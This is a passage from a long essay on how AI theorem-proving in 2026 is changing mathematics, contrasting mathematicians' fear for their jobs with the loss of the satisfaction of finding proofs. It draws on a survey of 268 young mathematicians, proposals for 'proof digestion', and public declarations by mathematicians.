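In July the first assumption still matched what many mathematicians saw. Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 of them at the congress and was surprised by how many were optimistic. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, paid $200 a month for an AI system that searched the literature, filled gaps in proofs and reviewed his drafts. He formed his own picture of a project and chose the methods, then had the AI work out the details. It also directed him to the results he needed, whereas before he might have read a 500-page textbook that turned out to be useless. He said this made him more motivated. Many others also used AI for proofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 1,225 research papers whose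 authors reported that AI had helped construct them.

Two days after the Millennium Prize result, Baker (2026) still called AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Baker had used it to prove new theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. Career stage probably affects how mathematicians feel about AI. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established.

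Jacob Tsimerman rejected the first assumption. He also won a Fields Medal in Philadelphia, where he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. When the reporter suggested that AI might never be good at building theories, he replied that people had first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research. He expected it to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), a blog post from August, likewise predicted that anyone who hoped AI could not pose problems, build theories or write explanations would be disappointed. OpenAI benefits when people believe such predictions, but the results of the next four months fit Tsimerman's prediction better than Deng's.

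The second assumption is doubtful whatever AI can do, because some mathematicians enjoy the technical details most.

Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, offers a reassurance that holds even if Tsimerman is right. In a blog post, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks a mathematician who walked in would be "unbelievably excited", start asking questions at once, and work until they understood the answers.

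Reading a hard proof can take weeks of concentration, so the library would still offer some process satisfaction, as well as the outcome satisfaction of seeing a question settled. But nobody there would ever be the first to find anything. A mathematician with Pavel's temperament might be happy there, while one with Ilse's would miss the search. Litt's example is also about what a mathematician would want to do, and someone could want to do it without being paid.

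In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of the MIT mathematics department, also discuss pay. They want the profession to give up what they call its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on publication lists and on who proved a theorem first. Under their proposal, departments would instead reward deep understanding, judgement and communication. They would hire largely based on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and papers alone would no longer be decisive.

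Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that jobs will exist. Universities change slowly, and students still want human teachers. Donors have endowed some posts specifically for pure mathematics. People with doctorates in mathematics have done well outside universities. Etingof and Gerovitch admit that AI may eventually choose research questions better than people do, and that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions.

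Their argument goes further than the others because it does not assume that AI will stop improving. But the part about jobs is most helpful to people who already have one. An endowment can preserve a professorship, but someone finishing a doctorate still has to wait for one to become vacant. The other part would require people who trained to find proofs to take pride in something else. The survey of young mathematicians published later that month gives some idea of how many would accept that.

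### Goals that used to go together

In his lecture at the July congress, Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, explained why the profession suddenly had to choose between proving and understanding. He described "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and urged his audience to ask why they do mathematics at all (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). Mathematicians have many reasons, he said, and for a long time they could talk about one or two without worrying about the rest, because the goals were aligned. Someone who solved a hard problem usually understood the subject better afterwards and drew other people into working on it.

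Suppose a doctoral student spends a year proving a lemma, a smaller result that she needs for a larger one. Besides the proof, she gains a new technique, a year of absorbing work, a published paper that may get her a job, and something to explain at seminars. If an AI proves the lemma in an hour, mathematicians still have the proof, but she gets none of the rest unless somebody arranges for her to get it in another way.

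Tao warned that mathematicians were very close to seeing a machine prove and check a major result that no human could explain. Even he did not expect the most famous case so soon. About a month before Alpöge's announcement, he guessed that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech. Within days of the announcement, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began work on a version of the proof that people could read. In a smaller example over the summer, Alpöge announced a 668-dimensional construction that mathematicians had long believed possible, in a post of 24,000 plus and minus signs (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

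Even before AI, proving theorems did not always help other mathematicians understand a subject. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston recalled that early in his career he had quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but had been much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area, and it died out. Thurston concluded that people wanted personal understanding more than answers. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears that almost all of mathematics will end up the same way, with a vastly larger literature and no community of experts who understand it.

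Collas (2026) offers more comfort, concluding that mathematicians are anxious about the wrong loss. On this view, theorems and proofs were always a residue of the work, and the real product is human understanding, which machines do not supply. That may be a good account of what the world gets from mathematics, but understanding was only one of the things Mira got from her year. She can accept that understanding matters most to everyone else and still miss the search.

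### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

Most of the people who offered these reassurances have permanent posts. Younger mathematicians had also heard blunter messages. Two days after AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience was angry and interrupted every slide with many questions.

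Three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on 29 October 2026. It reports the views of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. According to DeepTech, the three had planned a small questionnaire within their own department, for a letter to the faculty about the trouble AI was causing, but people passed the questionnaire on and it spread around the world.

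The sample is self-selected and probably includes too many worried people, and the three students say that it does not represent mathematicians in general. Almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when they knew about the summer's results but not about OpenAI's mass release or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they might answer differently now. At an MIT panel in mid-November, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

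The table combines figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). The percentages exclude people who skipped the question. The last column shows which loss an unfavourable answer could reflect.

| Subject of the question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer | Loss it could reflect |
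|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | Either |
| Getting a permanent (tenured) post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | Job loss |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | Either |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | Mainly craft loss |
| An AI solving a problem they had worked on | 76.5% unhappy | Few (6 people "very happy") | Either |

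The first question was about change over the previous couple of months, so it does not show how many will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who gave up. On another question, 81% said they had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to.

Respondents used AI even when they disliked it. Among those who described their use, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors, 54% to prove particular results and 13% to write complete proofs. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of those who used AI for research paid for it themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. It attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Nolan Lawson described similar pressure among programmers.

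The written comments describe losses that the percentages do not show separately. One research group told a visitor about a problem they had worked on for months, and he agreed to solve it with them without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI-written proof. Other respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work at conferences or online, and no longer list open questions at the end of their papers. Students who went to their supervisors for help were told to ask an AI. Several professors sent one young researcher AI-generated proofs and wanted help checking them.

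These comments show a loss of community, which Gheaus and Herzog list among the goods of work. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal would probably help most here. If the department had cared less about who proved a result first, the visitor would have had less reason to break the agreement, and the group would have lost less when he did.

### Explaining AI's proofs for a living

Several established mathematicians have suggested that if AI finds the proofs, people could take on what they call "proof digestion". Mathematicians would turn a machine's proof into something people can follow, draw out the new concepts, write surveys and textbooks, and explain the ideas to colleagues. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that Gowers imagines a mathematician choosing from a vast body of AI-generated mathematics and writing a book about the selection. Gowers proposes giving more credit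 to people who explain and integrate such results than to people who generate them.

In a survey by Brandenberger and her colleagues, more than half of respondents said they would rather leave the profession if mathematical research came to consist only of digesting and explaining AI's proofs.

This result tests a reassurance more directly than any other in the survey. Respondents considered a future in which mathematicians still had something useful to do, and most did not want it. The word "only" matters, since many mathematicians like writing and teaching as part of a job that also includes research. A large minority did not say they would leave, and saying you would leave in a survey is easier than giving up a career.

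Respondents' reasons for choosing mathematics make the answer harder to interpret. They most often selected understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. DeepTech uses this ranking to explain their refusal, but at first sight it suggests that they would accept. Someone who explains proofs all day should come to understand a field deeply, and Thurston and Tao would say that this person is doing the most valuable part of mathematics.

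One respondent's comment suggests a way to reconcile the two. The respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley below will not know why the bridge has to be where it is. For this respondent, deep understanding comes from the search. If many others meant the same thing when they chose "understanding", digestion would give them a weaker version of the understanding they came for. It would also let them appreciate beauty but not create it.

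Status may also play a part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that under the profession's unwritten rules, explanatory writing counts against a mathematician and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who thought that people who make things were largely justified in scorning people who explain them. A young mathematician who has learned these rules might turn down explanatory work because colleagues look down on it. That reluctance could weaken if departments began to reward explanation, but such rewards would not satisfy someone who loves finding proofs.

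Some respondents raised a more practical objection. They said digestion was an idea for professors with secure posts and technology companies, and asked who would fund large numbers of young people, year after year, to tidy up proofs that machines had already found. One compared the cost of a postdoc, about $40,000 a year, with $2,000 of AI use for a professor.

Proof digestion resembles Ilse's supervisory work, but this objection applies to it more strongly. Her company needs somebody to read the agent's code because a mistake could charge a shopper twice. When Lean has already checked a proof, nothing breaks if nobody explains it. An employer therefore has less reason to pay for an explanation, since the benefits of understanding are spread widely and may take decades to arrive.

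In October the Simons Foundation, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme of grants and resources for workshops, for checking AI-assisted results and for developing standards. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that this would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs, DeepTech reports. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that teaching is a much larger source of income. A lecturer who explains AI's proofs to students would fit easily into an existing university, so the objection is weaker for lecturers than for postdocs, whose pay comes mainly from research money.

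Mathematicians who turn to explaining results to escape Tsimerman's prediction may have to retrain again, because AI may take over that work too. Mathematicians already report that chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the people who wrote them, according to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026). *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes judging mathematicians by what they have helped others understand, but concedes that curation, synthesis and judgement may not remain uniquely human.

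### Job fear and craft loss in the answers

The survey results do not show which loss made people less likely to stay, because most respondents faced both. While 69.9% said they were less likely to stay, 76.3% said a permanent post would be harder to get. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% must have said both, which is about two-thirds of those less likely to stay. Anywhere from none to a third of that group may have had reasons unconnected with the job market.

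Funding cuts can make scientists pessimistic about their careers even when their skills are not under threat. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical research, conducted shortly after the US government began cutting science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier, and the share who were satisfied with having pursued a doctorate fell by 16 points. American mathematicians also depend partly on government funding, so some of their pessimism may have little to do with how AI affects their daily work.

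The question about one's own problem has the same difficulty. If an AI solves a student's problem, the student loses the search for a solution and the authorship of it, but also a publication that might have led to a job. The visitor's e-mail would have upset the research group for both reasons.

The digestion question comes closest to isolating craft loss because it specifies the work, but it doesn't specify pay or security. So some respondents may have refused because they thought nobody would fund digestion. A researcher could fix this by offering everyone the same permanent post at the same salary, with finding proofs as the work in one version and explaining AI's proofs in the other. The researcher could then ask how much salary people would give up to find proofs, just as Dana would accept lower pay to keep coding.

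A few people have distinguished losing their job from losing the work itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student who had intended to become an academic describes deciding, "heartbroken", to leave after the doctorate. The student says the reason is neither job security nor AI's superior ability, and describes loving the weeks of failure on a lemma, the walks to clear one's head, and slowly realising why a solution had to take the form it did. "Math 2.0" is Tao's name for a future in which mathematicians spend less time solving problems and more on explanation, frameworks and synthesis. The student accepts that these activities are valuable but asks, "What if I do not want to spend my professional life doing these activities?"

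This student is giving up the job over the loss of the craft, so a guaranteed post in Math 2.0 would not help. The essay also contains a practical objection, that established mathematicians can direct an AI well because they learned which questions are worth pursuing by failing at hard ones, and their students may never get that experience. This concern is consistent with Anthropic's short experiment, in which mostly junior engineers learned less when they used AI.

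Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, replied three days later in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026). He had earlier said it would be paradoxical for people not to want to join a field during a scientific revolution. He agrees that AI threatens the way mathematics works and that those with secure jobs have a duty to protect people who may suffer. But he urges the student's generation to stay and change the profession from within, since nobody is in charge of it.

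His answer is better than it may look to someone who has already decided to leave, because mathematicians have more control over their working conditions than most programmers do. They choose whom to hire and what work to admire. The mathematician Weinreich has called for departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI and to give extra weight to papers written without it, though Windows on Theory points out that it is unclear whether such papers could cite results that AI had found. Etingof and Gerovitch also want the profession to respect those who choose not to use AI. A department could therefore pay the student to struggle with lemmas, but it could not promise that nobody would use AI to prove the same lemmas.

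Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, does not expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it", Quanta Magazine reports. An established professor can go on proving theorems, and mathematics needs little more than time and paper, so a person can practise it at home far more fully than Ilse could build a payment system. But Aaronson has lost the sense that the result depends on him, which in Gheaus and Herzog's terms is closer to social contribution than to excellence.

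In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol invites mathematicians to write free answers to 6 or 14 questions, some about their position in the profession and the economy. He posts the replies publicly and says that the questionnaire is not a rigorous survey. Readers can see what each person fears and whether that person has a secure job, which the MIT percentages do not show. A commenter would have preferred anonymous multiple-choice questions, with the answers broken down by career stage, employment and home ownership. That breakdown would help to separate the two losses, particularly if tenured professors turned out to be nearly as unhappy as postdocs.

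### What the declarations defend

Mathematicians have also tried to describe as a group what they stand to lose. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a conference in September 2025, names five characteristic values of mathematical research and describes how AI threatens each one. It makes recommendations to individuals, mathematical organisations, policymakers and AI companies. Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the declaration. He shares the fear that mathematical culture could be destroyed, but sees no practical way to slow AI down.

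On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced the Millennium Prize result, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They call this "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community", because they see solving problems as only ever a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed within days.

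The medallists have good reason to base their argument on harm to mathematics and its community. Mathematicians ask the public for money, and few taxpayers would agree to wait longer for results so that a few specialists could enjoy looking for them. Essayists write more openly about the personal loss. Hampshire, in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, writes of "a profound spiritual crisis" after the summer's counterexamples. A writer in Boston Review calls mathematical research one of the last examples of unalienated labour, work that still belongs to the person who does it.

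Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to the function of mathematics, and points out that either could happen without the other. Mathematicians could also lose their craft without either happening. A department might keep all its posts, and AI might help people understand more mathematics than ever, while nobody in the department found a proof.

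Mathematicians' organisations disagree on how worried to be. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who is launching a journal of AI-assisted mathematics, called the Riemann proof a good omen and expects people's taste in choosing problems to become their most valuable ability. The German Mathematical Society said on 13 November that a mathematician's job is more than checking what machines produce, and called for better conditions for young researchers. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that until the end of August hiring had still depended on who proved a theorem first. He wants departments to give more weight to clear explanation, to building a community and to opening up new directions. Of these, opening up new directions would probably appeal most to young mathematicians who do not want to spend their careers explaining, but it is also the work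 for which they would most need experience of finding proofs themselves.
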